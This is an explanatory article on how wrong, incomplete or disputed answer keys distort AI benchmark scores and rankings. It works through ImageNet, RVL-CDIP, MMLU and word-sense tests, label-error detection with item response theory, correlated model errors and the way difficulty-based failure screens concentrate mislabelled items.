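# Are AI benchmark scores inflated when the reference answers are wrong, incomplete or disputed?

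## What a benchmark score compares

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a standard test for comparing models. It has a set of items (such as photographs, exam questions or programming tasks), a stored answer for each item, and a rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Researchers use the scores to decide which methods work, and chief executives cite them to shareholders, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes. Some stored answers are wrong because the people or programs that produced them made mistakes. Others are correct but leave out other correct answers, or record one side of a question on which reasonable people disagree. A score based on such answers can overstate or understate what the model can do.

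Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of a classic benchmark: a problem that specifies what the model must predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model must name the digit, and current methods score about 99.87 percent. Today's language models train on huge amounts of web text instead, so their benchmarks consist mostly of the evaluation portion.

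Most benchmarks are static, which means that the builders collect the answers once and every later model faces the same items and the same answers. *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on checking the claims in long AI-written research reports, calls this routine "annotate-once-then-score" and writes it as a formula:

Score = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Here N is the number of items, ŷᵢ is the model's output on item i, and yᵢ is the label a person gave that item. The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The formula uses the human label in place of the correct answer, which assumes that the label is accurate and complete.

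A benchmark stores a label, text, query or test for each item, called the item's *reference answer*. The benchmark's *answer key* is the set of all its reference answers.

### Where the reference answers come from

ImageNet, the photograph collection at the centre of computer vision in the 2010s, shows how much the method of collection matters. Its builders ran image searches for the category names, mainly on the photo site Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the results. There were about 49,000 of these workers in 167 countries, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the workers were asked only to confirm that the named object was in the picture, and were shown no other label. So a worker who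 saw a desk under the heading "computer mouse" just had to find a mouse in the picture. The version that researchers usually mean by "ImageNet" has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images, which in practice serves as the test set.

Other answer keys take their labels from an archive. RVL-CDIP, the usual test for sorting scanned documents into types such as letter, memo and invoice, draws its 400,000 pages from files that tobacco companies had to release in litigation. Lawyers needed that archive for discovery, and its tags were patchy. The benchmark's creators never published definitions of the 16 categories, so Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had to write criteria before they could count errors.

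Language model benchmarks draw on more mixed sources. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 43.3 percent had at least some items written by hand, 42.6 percent reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38.2 percent used human exams or other existing material, and 31.2 percent had items generated by a language model. The shares overlap because only a third of the benchmarks had a single source. Reusing items also copies any errors in the old answer key unless somebody checks it. Programming benchmarks often take a task from a public software project and use the tests its programmers wrote as the reference answer.

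### Grading an output

The most common rule is exact match, which gives the point only if the output equals the reference answer. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3 percent of their benchmarks, and it was the only rule in 40.7 percent. Exact match suits multiple choice well, but with free text it can mark correct answers wrong even when the reference answer is right. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives a case in which the reference answer was "$5" and the grading program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Softer matching, which gives partial credit, appeared in 20.9 percent of the benchmarks. A second language model judged the outputs in 17.1 percent, and people rated them in 13.0 percent. For code, the grader runs the tests to check whether the program passes.

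*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) applies *multi-label accuracy* to ImageNet, which counts an answer as correct if it names any object in the picture that belongs to one of the classes. The original ImageNet competition instead allowed five guesses per image. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule can give odd results. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks because one guess matches the label. A model that guesses two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign fails, though all five are plausible for a picture of a dog in a street.

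*Accuracy* is the share of items that the model gets right under whichever rule applies. It doesn't fit a task where the model returns a list, such as every object in a photograph or every relevant page for a search. Suppose the key lists four objects on a desk, and a detector (a program that draws a box round each object and names it) returns five boxes, three of which match objects in the key.

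- *Precision* is the share of the returned boxes that match: 3 of 5, or 60 percent.
- *Recall* is the share of the listed objects that the detector found: 3 of 4, or 75 percent.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. It drops to zero if either of them does.

*Average precision* also depends on order. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the grader checks the boxes from most to least confident. Suppose the first, third and fourth boxes match listed objects. Precision is 1/1 at the first match, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth object, which counts as zero, so the average over the four objects is 0.60. The Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* defines average precision this way for search engines, and the result is close to the area under a curve of precision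 against recall. Object detection adds a matching rule, which *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) sets out. A box has to overlap a listed object by enough, and each listed object can match only one box. All these measures treat the key's list as complete.

### Measured score, true score and the three defects

The *measured score* is what a model gets against the existing answer key. The *true score* is what it would get against a correct and complete standard for every item, where such a standard exists. A measured score above the true score is *inflation*, and one below it is *deflation*. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, make nearly the same distinction between "original accuracy" and "corrected accuracy". Their corrected accuracy is an estimate of the true score, because the human reviewers who supply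 the corrections can also err.

One photograph in ImageNet has the single label "computer mouse". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and also found a keyboard, its space bar, a desk, a mobile phone and a window shade, all of which have their own ImageNet classes. The reference answer is correct, but the key has *incomplete labels*. A model that answers "computer keyboard" is marked wrong for a correct answer, which deflates its score.

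If the stored label had been "toaster", with no toaster in the image, it would be a *wrong label*. A model that names the mouse would lose the point and a model that answers "toaster" would gain one, so a wrong label can lower or raise a score. Volkov and colleagues show a real case, a suspension bridge that ImageNet labels "pier". Models often repeat wrong labels when their training data has the same kinds of errors. Larson and Leach found wrong labels on about 10.5 percent of RVL-CDIP's pages, while the best reported accuracy is 98.8 percent. If the test pages share that error rate, the leading model must have earned points for repeating the wrong label on at least nine pages in every hundred.

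A *disputed label* is one on which competent, careful people disagree. For example, the annotators who worked with Volkov and colleagues kept asking whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. Such disagreements don't come from mistakes, and looking more closely at the picture won't settle them.

In practice the defects occur together. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspect ImageNet images, then showed each one to five crowd workers with the stored label and an alternative. They counted the stored label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it alone, which happened for 2,916 images. The stored label was wrong for the 1,428 images where a majority chose the alternative and the 293 where a majority chose neither label. For another 597, a majority chose both labels, so the key was incomplete. The remaining 598 had no majority. Not all of these should be counted as disputed,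 because five crowd workers can disagree about a snake species that a zoologist would identify at once.

*Re-annotation* is the relabelling of an existing test set, by people, models or both, to find and repair its defects. After re-annotation, *lenient scoring* accepts the old reference answer as well as the corrected ones, and *strict scoring* accepts only the corrected ones.

Benchmarks also accumulate defective items when their builders select for difficulty. A *failure screen* is a rule that keeps an item only if chosen models get it wrong. It keeps hard items, but also easy items with a wrong answer key, because a good model's correct answers to those are marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tried screens on ImageNet's validation images and found that strict ones kept mostly images with wrong labels and scenes with several objects. It estimates that about 36 percent of the images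 in ImageNet-Hard, a set chosen for difficulty, have a wrong label.

### When no true score exists

The definition of the true score includes the condition "where such a standard exists" because some labels are disputed. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts questions such as "Does this image contain a bird?", where people largely agree and a single right answer makes sense, with questions such as "Is this comment toxic?", where it often doesn't. Plank also distinguishes annotation errors from genuine variation, though the two look identical in the recorded labels. An annotation error is a slip, such as a lapse of attention, that the annotator would take back. Genuine variation remains when everybody has given their best judgement, because the item is ambiguous, people see the matter differently, or several answers are acceptable.

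When annotators disagree, benchmarks usually store the majority label as the reference answer. If three out of five annotators call a comment toxic, the reference answer is "toxic", and a model that answers "not toxic" is marked wrong. One alternative is a *soft label*, which stores the distribution of votes (60 percent toxic, 40 percent not) so that the model's own probabilities can be compared with it. The resulting score is well defined, but it measures how well the model predicts the spread of human opinion, which is a different quantity.

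A convention can settle some disputes. Volkov and colleagues dealt with toy guns by adding a tag, "rendition", for toys, drawings and other imitations. A true score then exists relative to that rule, though a team using a different rule would get a different score. No such convention is available for the emotional tone of a sentence. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33 percent of the error on GoEmotions, a set of short texts with emotion labels, is irreducible. The precision of such estimates depends heavily on how many people labelled each text. Even so, a model that scores well below 100 percent on GoEmotions may have much less room to improve than its score suggests.

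Northcutt and colleagues excluded images with no single agreed label from their corrected accuracy, because it is unclear what the measure would mean for those images.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that bad reference answers "inflate" benchmark scores may mean that a number is too high, that a ranking is wrong, or that progress is illusory. One of these can be true without the others. If two models score 92 and 90 percent but their true scores are 88 and 86, both numbers are too high but the ranking is correct. If they score 91 and 90 but their true scores are 87 and 89, the ranking is wrong as well. If leaderboard scores rise from 70 to 90 while true scores rise from 68 to 85, the progress is real but overstated. It would be illusory only if measured scores rose and true scores did not.

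Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from the ImageNet literature that rankings of models carry over to other image tests far better than absolute scores do. Northcutt and colleagues found that removing or correcting the label errors in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image set, left the relative rankings of models unchanged, though they warn that somewhat more errors would have reversed some of them. But Stanford HAI reports that the language model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest place to second after researchers revised a benchmark. Label errors are most likely to change the order of models whose scores are close. On RVL-CDIP, for example, LayoutLMv3 leads its predecessor by 0.19 points, while about one label in ten in the answer key is wrong.

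### Two other reasons to distrust a score

Defects in the answer key are easy to confuse with *sampling error*, which comes from the chance selection of test items. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent will score within about two points of that on most random sets of 1,000 items, and within about one point on sets of 4,000. Adding items shrinks sampling error but does not fix a bad key, because if one label in ten is wrong, a test ten times as long will still have one in ten wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the standard statistical conditions for trusting a score, which are that the test data are independent of the model, that they are a fair random sample, and that there are enough of them. A benchmark can meet all of these with a key full of errors, since the statistics estimate agreement with the labels. Error bars do not account for defects in the key for the same reason, and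 only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Training on the test*, which researchers also call contamination, is a separate fault. The answer key may be perfect, but the model has seen the items in training and can answer from memory. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of benchmarks on which scores have stopped rising, records contamination and mislabelling as distinct issues. Larson and Leach also measure them separately, and find that besides the wrong labels, 35.2 percent of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training portion. The two faults can compound each other, because if the training copy carries the same wrong label as the test page, the model learns that label and is marked correct for repeating it.

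## When a wrong label raises a score and when it lowers it

A wrong label can lower or raise a model's score, so the overall effect depends on how the model answers the mislabeled items. For items with exactly one right answer, such as multiple-choice questions, a short calculation gives the net effect.

Suppose that a share e of the items have wrong labels. On all the other items the grader marks the model correctly, so they add the same amount to the measured score as to the true score. Among the items with wrong labels, let m be the share on which the model's answer matches the wrong label, and t the share on which the model gives the right answer. The measured score counts the matches and the true score counts the right answers, which leaves:

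Measured score − true score = e × (m − t)

Inflation therefore occurs only if m is larger than t, meaning that on questions where the key is wrong, the model gives the key's answer more often than the right one. The error rate e limits the size of the effect but does not determine its direction.

Take a test of 1,000 questions, 60 of which have wrong labels, and two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
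|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 940 questions with correct labels | 885 | 855 |
| Right answers on the 60 questions with wrong labels | 15 | 45 |
| Matches with the wrong label | 40 | 5 |
| Other wrong answers on those 60 | 5 | 10 |
| True score | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Measured score | 92.5% | 86.0% |

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 60 of them with wrong labels, and two models each answer 900 questions correctly. On the 60 mislabeled questions, Model A matches the wrong label 40 times and gives the right answer 15 times, so its score rises by 25 questions, or 2.5 points. Model B matches the wrong label 5 times and gives the right answer 45 times, so its score falls by 40 questions, or 4 points. A leaderboard would put A 6.5 points ahead, even though the two models are equally accurate. With 6 percent of the labels wrong, the gap between two equally accurate models could reach 12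 points, if one matched every wrong label and the other answered all the mislabeled questions correctly.

### Guessers, strong models and the ceiling

A model that picks at random among four options matches the wrong label on a quarter of the affected items and gives the right answer on another quarter. Since m equals t, its expected score is 25 percent, the same as its true score, however many labels are wrong.

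Better models lose more points to wrong labels. If a model answers a share t of the mislabeled items correctly and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it matches the wrong label on a share m = (1 − t)/3 of them. With 6 percent of the labels wrong, a model that is right on half of the affected items loses 2 points, one that is right on 90 percent loses 5.2, and one that is always right loses 6.

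A model that makes no errors therefore scores 1 − e, which is 94 percent here. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels, and one that scores 97 percent must have matched at least half of them. In a real case, the leading model on RVL-CDIP, the set of scanned documents, matched at least 88 percent of the wrong labels if Larson and Leach's error rate holds for the test pages. This reasoning holds only if the labels counted in e are wrong. A page that is both a letter and a memo has two acceptable labels, and a flawless model could match either.

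A model can score below the ceiling and still gain points from wrong labels. Model A scored 92.5 percent, below the 94 percent ceiling, but it matched two thirds of the wrong labels.

### Random mistakes in the key

Random mistakes in an answer key don't cancel out. They tend to lower a good model's score, because most of its answers are correct and a wrong label is much more likely to mark a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct. Some researchers have concluded that label noise is not a serious problem, but Northcutt and colleagues point out that this work mostly concerns training data, where models can often learn well despite wrong labels.

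Suppose the 6 percent of wrong labels fall on items at random, regardless of difficulty, and models spread their own mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Models with true scores of 90 and 80 percent would then score 84.8 and 75.6 percent. Both scores are too low, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 9.2, but the order is right. Random noise therefore distorts the scores but does little harm to the ranking, apart from making models with similar scores harder to rank.

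In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) reaches a similar view from fields such as medicine and satellite mapping, where researchers have long had to grade classifiers against imperfect references. Foody simulated a yes-or-no classifier that gets 80 percent of both the positive and the negative cases right, and compared it with references that were wrong on 2, 10 or 18 percent of cases. Accuracy measures usually come out too low when the reference's errors are independent of the classifier's. By the identity above, this classifier would score 74 percent against a reference with 10 percent independent errors. With only two possible answers, a wrong answer on a mislabeled case always matches the label, so the score is inflated when the classifier is right on less than half of the mislabeled cases.

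Accuracy measures come out too high when the classifier's errors fall largely on the same cases as the errors in the reference labels. In Foody's most extreme simulation, the classifier was no better than a coin toss, and 30 percent of the reference labels were wrong in ways that the classifier shared. It still got a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, which should be zero for a coin toss.

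Wrong labels are harmless only if they are unrelated to the model's own mistakes, and they seldom are. In an example from Northcutt and colleagues, an annotator is more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. A model that confuses big cats will tend to give the same wrong answer. When people checked the suspect labels in ten well-known test sets, most of the errors were systematic mislabelling of this kind.

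### The same answers under two keys

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers for the identity. It studies a test in which a system has to choose the sense of a word in a given sentence from a list in the dictionary database WordNet. Other researchers had already corrected the test in 2022. Philippov and colleagues used a panel of models to pick out 363 suspicious labels, then gave them to three professional lexicographers. A label was changed if at least two of the three agreed on another sense. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861 items.

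One of the changed labels is for the word "fields" in a sentence about American companies that won stakes in "just two of the 10 auctioned fields". The old label defined it as cleared farmland, but all three lexicographers chose the sense of an area with something valuable underground, such as an oil field.

The team then graded each system's saved answers under both the old key and the new one, so every change in the score came from the labels. GPT-5.5 gave the new answer on 190 of the 211 corrected items and the old one on 5, so t was 90 percent and m about 2 percent. With 4.3 percent of the labels wrong, the old key lowered GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points, from 95.6 to 91.8 percent.

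ConSeC, a specialised system trained on older hand-annotated text, gave the new answer on 113 of the items and the old one on 79, so its gains and losses nearly cancelled and its score rose by 0.7 points. SANDWiCH, also a specialised system, fell from 86.1 to 85.2 percent, so the old answers had inflated its score. SANDWiCH beat GPT-5.5 by 86.6 to 85.4 percent on the original labels, from before the 2022 corrections, but is more than ten points behind it on the newest labels.

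The item selection somewhat favours GPT-5.5, because the panel that chose which labels to review was built around that model. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the panel had finished, shows nearly the same pattern, with 177 new answers and 17 old ones.

### How a model comes to repeat the key's mistakes

Wrong labels most often raise a score when the training labels come from the same kind of process as the test labels. ConSeC and related systems learn from SemCor, a hand-labelled collection of 226,036 words in context. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of it, which changed 21.3 percent of the labels, and then retrained three older systems without changing anything else. ConSeC's score rose from 82.3 to 87.6 percent on test labels that had been corrected in 2022 and were not part of the relabelling. It gained less than half as much on the original test labels, because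 they mark some of its improved answers as wrong.

The gains came entirely from words whose correct sense is not the first one in WordNet's list, where the three systems improved by 11.7 to 17.6 points. On words where the first sense is correct, they lost between 0.5 and 3.3 points. SemCor's annotators had apparently chosen the first sense too often, and the systems trained on their labels had learned to do the same. A test key with the same bias raises such systems' scores. Image classifiers can also learn biases from old labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the ImageNet photographs with wrong labels, the models that matched the old labels best did worst on the corrected ones.

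A second route is memory. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a system for searching very large training collections, found many benchmark questions in them, and in a large majority of cases the stored answer was next to the question. Some came from the websites that the benchmark builders had used, and others from papers and blogs that quoted an item as an example. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the stored answer for 41.2 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, when given only the first 40 percent of each problem's text. For a model that recalls answers in this way, or has memorised the published fix to a programming task, m approaches 1.

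The third route arises when a language model writes the key or grades in place of one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to a multiple-choice exam as the key for all the others. Each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the model that supplied it, especially those from the same company or family, because they made many of the same mistakes. It deflated the scores of more accurate models, which lost a point wherever they were right and the key was wrong. A perfect model's score would have equaled the key's accuracy, which is the 1 − e ceiling again.

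### Finding wrong labels in the pattern of answers

If strong models avoid wrong labels and weak models sometimes match them by chance, comparing many models' answers should reveal which labels are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used this idea to build a detector. They collected the answers of 114 models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three benchmarks had factual answers: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and multiple-choice versions of two mathematics problem sets. The other four were preference benchmarks, where the model picks the best of two or more responses to a prompt.

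Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together, from the full table of who got what right. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the chance that a model matches the reference answer is:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, for instance by guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. A hard item with a correct label has a high b, but its ceiling is still near 1 because a good enough model gets it right. An item with a wrong label has a low ceiling because greater ability doesn't help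 a model match the label.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the generally better models did better. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted the curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. They flagged the item if the curve with a ceiling of 0 fitted the answers better. An ordinary fit, which estimates the ceiling from the data, can give a misleading value. For one wrongly labelled item in the benchmark RewardBench 2, it gave a ceiling of 0.73. Comparing the two forced fits avoids this problem and also ranks the items from most to least suspicious.

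The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could analyse, just under 5 percent. To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and decide whether each label was wrong, correct or subjective. Excluding subjective items, 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. Of all the flagged items, 81 percent were either wrong or subjective, compared with 3 percent of unflagged items. Most of the signal comes from the strongest models. Counting how many of the top ten models rejected each label gave 91.5 percent precision in the first 200 items.

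Errors were spread very unevenly across the benchmarks. The method flagged less than 1 percent of the mathematics exam questions but 32 percent of the hard chat items in RM-Bench, one of the preference benchmarks. Many of the wrong labels came from mechanical rules, such as one that marks a response as better because it meets a format requirement, even if another response serves the user better. Others were copied from earlier benchmarks. In one case, the response labeled as better on a question about business etiquette in Japan says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Land and Bikel attribute that label to an automatic judge's bias toward long answers.

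The audit also measured how often models agreed with the labels it had flagged. Six of the 114 were reward models, which score responses so that developers can use the scores to train other models. On the preference benchmarks, one of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the flagged labels 78 percent of the time, against 38 percent for its peers. If the models matched all wrong labels at these rates, then on a test with two responses per item and 10 percent wrong labels, Skywork's score would be 5.6 points too high and its peers' scores 2.4 points too low, an advantage of 8 points unrelated to how well it judges responses.

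Land and Bikel suggest two explanations for Skywork-Reward V2's agreement with bad labels. The model learned from about 40 million pairs of responses taken from public preference data, which may have included the test items or close variants of them, and its developers may also have tuned it towards these benchmarks. Nobody outside the company can check, because the training data for this version isn't public. A model could also agree with bad labels because it uses the same rule of thumb that produced them. Agreement with labels that stronger models reject is still a useful warning sign, because it helps distinguish models that know the right answer from models that have learned the answer key.

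The 95 percent figure is based on the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which was one of the 114 models. Leaving it out of the panel barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, though this doesn't rule out a bias that many of the models share. The detector needs a large and varied panel. With 57 models, 97 percent of its top 100 flags were right, but with seven models, only 71 percent were.

Some difficult questions with correct labels look exactly like mislabelled ones. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option, stronger models match the label less often, just as they do when the label is wrong. Six GPQA questions showed this pattern. Land and Bikel treated them as correctly labelled because experts had written and validated them, and they recommend having people review the flagged questions.

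### Errors that models share

Wrong options that attract many models are common enough to affect scores. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that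 miss a question choose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

All these counts treat an answer as wrong when it differs from the key, so wrong labels in the key can produce the same pattern. Suppose two models are each right on 95 percent of 1,000 questions, their mistakes are unrelated, and 50 of the labels are wrong. On about 45 of those 50 questions, both models give the right answer and the grader records two identical errors. On the 950 correctly labelled questions, both are wrong on only two or three. Nearly all of their "shared errors" would come from wrong labels, and that share would grow as the models improved.

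This may explain part of a result on language models that judge other models' responses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading judges from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each agreed with the labels of RewardBench 2 on 91 to 93 percent of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Land and Bikel's audit included RewardBench 2, and their method flagged about a tenth of its items, slightly more than the 7 to 9 percent of pairs on which each judge disagreed with the labels.

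Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the labels, and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used a panel of ten weaker judges with an average accuracy of about 63 percent, whose own mistakes far outnumbered the flipped labels. The same number of bad labels would affect the correlation much more for judges that are right more than 90 percent of the time.

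Other evidence shows that models do share real mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that different models' errors on rough numerical estimates correlate at 0.59. An audit of its answer key flagged 5.5 percent of the items as possible label errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3 percent. So most of the overlap comes from something other than wrong labels, such as similar training text.

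Forecasting questions don't need annotators, because events settle the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 such questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since any two forecasters who give an event a 60 percent chance make the same error when it doesn't happen.

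On expert exams, the two causes are harder to separate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that, in a small exploratory sample, four models from two companies all missed the same 6 of 46 GPQA questions. It lists shared misconceptions and flawed questions among the possible reasons.

Mistakes that models share raise their scores only if the key contains the same mistakes. This is likely when a model wrote the key, but models also gain from a key written by people if they share those people's misconceptions and labelling habits. Land and Bikel's detector and Philippov and colleagues' panel both look for labels that models reject, so they will tend to find the wrong labels that lower scores and miss those that raise them.

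The lexicographers caught one wrong label that raised scores, in a sentence about a "180-page negotiation text". The old label defined "negotiation" here as a discussion meant to produce an agreement. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude all chose that sense, and each got a point for it under the old key. All three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating instead.

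## Wrong answers in exams written for language models

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to virology, was for several years the usual measure of what a language model knows. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 5,700 of its questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and released them as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49 percent of the exam's questions have an error. The reference answer may be wrong, several options or none may be right, or the question may be too unclear to answer. The errors are concentrated in certain subjects, such as virology, where 57 percent of the questions they checked had one.

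That error rate matters much more for a model that scores 90 percent than for one that scores 50. Leading models had passed 90 percent on MMLU when the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A model at that level misses fewer than ten questions in a hundred, and faulty questions could account for more than half of those. If its score then rises from 91 to 93 percent, the model may have learned more virology or may just have learned to reproduce wrong answers in the key.

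Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up items from fifteen popular older tests, including school arithmetic, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". These have almost no bad labels, so a wrong answer is nearly always the model's own mistake. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems. Bad labels in the original tests had hidden these failures, because when a model scores near the maximum, all its remaining errors can easily be blamed on the answer key.

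Some benchmark builders wrote harder exams so that scores would have more room to rise. To make sure the questions were hard, they often included a question only if current models got it wrong.

### How a failure screen collects wrong labels

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions for a new exam, and 50 of them have a wrong reference answer. The builders run a model on all 1,000 and keep only the questions where its answer differs from the reference answer. The model answers 80 percent of the 950 sound questions correctly, so 190 of them stay in. On the 50 bad questions, it gives the same wrong answer as the reference five times, so 45 stay in. The share of questions with wrong reference answers rises from 5 percent of the submissions to 19 percent of the exam (45 of 235).

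Filtering with a better model leaves a larger share of wrong keys in the exam. If the model answers 96 percent of the sound questions correctly and matches the wrong key on only two of the bad ones, 38 sound questions and 48 bad ones remain, so more than half of the exam has a wrong key.

*Hard or Mislabeled?*, by Haolin Guo of Meta, puts the relation in a formula:

θ = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the original pool, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive the screen, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the first example, 0.05 × 0.90 / 0.235 gives the same 19 percent. The error rate rises whenever the screen removes a larger share of the correctly labelled items than of the wrongly labelled ones, as it will with any competent model.

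### The effect measured on photographs

Guo tested this on ImageNet because two independent teams have had people relabel all 50,000 of its validation images. Guo could therefore run any screen on the images and count how many of those that passed had a wrong label. Guo used the newer relabelling, by Volkov and colleagues, as the main standard. By that standard, 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong, compared with 15.7 percent by the older one. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86 percent of the images.

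The filters were 103 publicly available image classifiers. A mild screen kept the images that a single ResNet-50, an older and widely used network, got wrong. These were a quarter of all the images, and 28 percent of them had a wrong label. The strictest screen kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 conventionally trained classifiers got wrong. The annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61 percent of those had a wrong label. Under the older relabelling, the figure was 69 percent.

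By these numbers, about one in five of the wrongly labelled images got past all 66 classifiers, compared with about one in sixty of the correctly labelled ones.

A further 26 percent of the surviving pictures had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name one of the others and be marked wrong. Only 11 percent were hard in the sense the builder intended, with a correct label and a single object that no classifier could name. For 71 percent of the surviving pictures, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture.

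As the screens got stricter, the share of wrong labels among the surviving items grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of survivors halved. The factor was 1.34 when Guo tightened the screen by adding more models, and 1.49 when a single model had to fail on more crops of the same image. Three halvings at 1.4 would raise an error rate of 11 percent to about 30 percent.

Guo also built an ordinary label-error detector, which averages the probability that the classifiers give to each image's stored label and flags the images with the lowest averages. When it flagged as many images as the strict screen, 58 percent of them had wrong labels, nearly as many as the strict screen caught, and 77 percent of the images were the same in both sets. A builder who applies a strict failure screen therefore selects items in roughly the same way as an auditor looking for bad labels, but publishes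 them instead of removing them.

### Where the curve fails

Guo fitted a curve to the screens made from those 66 classifiers and used it to predict the results of other screens. For two families of models not used in the fit, the predictions were off by 2.4 points on average. The curve also worked well for the rules used by two published benchmarks. ImageNet-D kept images that four models failed. When that rule is applied to ImageNet's own images, 41.4 percent of the selected images have wrong labels, and the curve predicted 41.5 percent. ImageNet-Hard kept an image only if one model failed on 324 different crops of it. That rule gives 53.6 percent wrong labels, and the curve predicted 47.3 percent.

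The curve missed badly in three places:

- **ImageNet-A.** The prediction was 60.4 percent and the measured figure 24.1. This screen lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which cuts the number of survivors without making the screen any better at catching wrong labels. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the same rule came within four points of its prediction.
- **CIFAR-10.** Only 0.8 percent of this small image set's labels are wrong, but the strictest screens left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels. The curve had predicted fewer. The best classifiers on CIFAR-10 almost never miss a correctly labelled image, so a strict screen leaves little except errors.
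- **ImageNet-V2.** In this newer set of 10,000 photographs, 67 percent of the images that all 66 classifiers missed had wrong labels, against a prediction of 46.

The figure of 1.4 is specific to ImageNet and shouldn't be applied to exams. Guo has a companion paper on text benchmarks in preparation, but the published tests cover only images and questions about images. The mechanism is more general than the figure, and the CIFAR-10 result is the worrying one for exam builders because the screening models are very good at that task.

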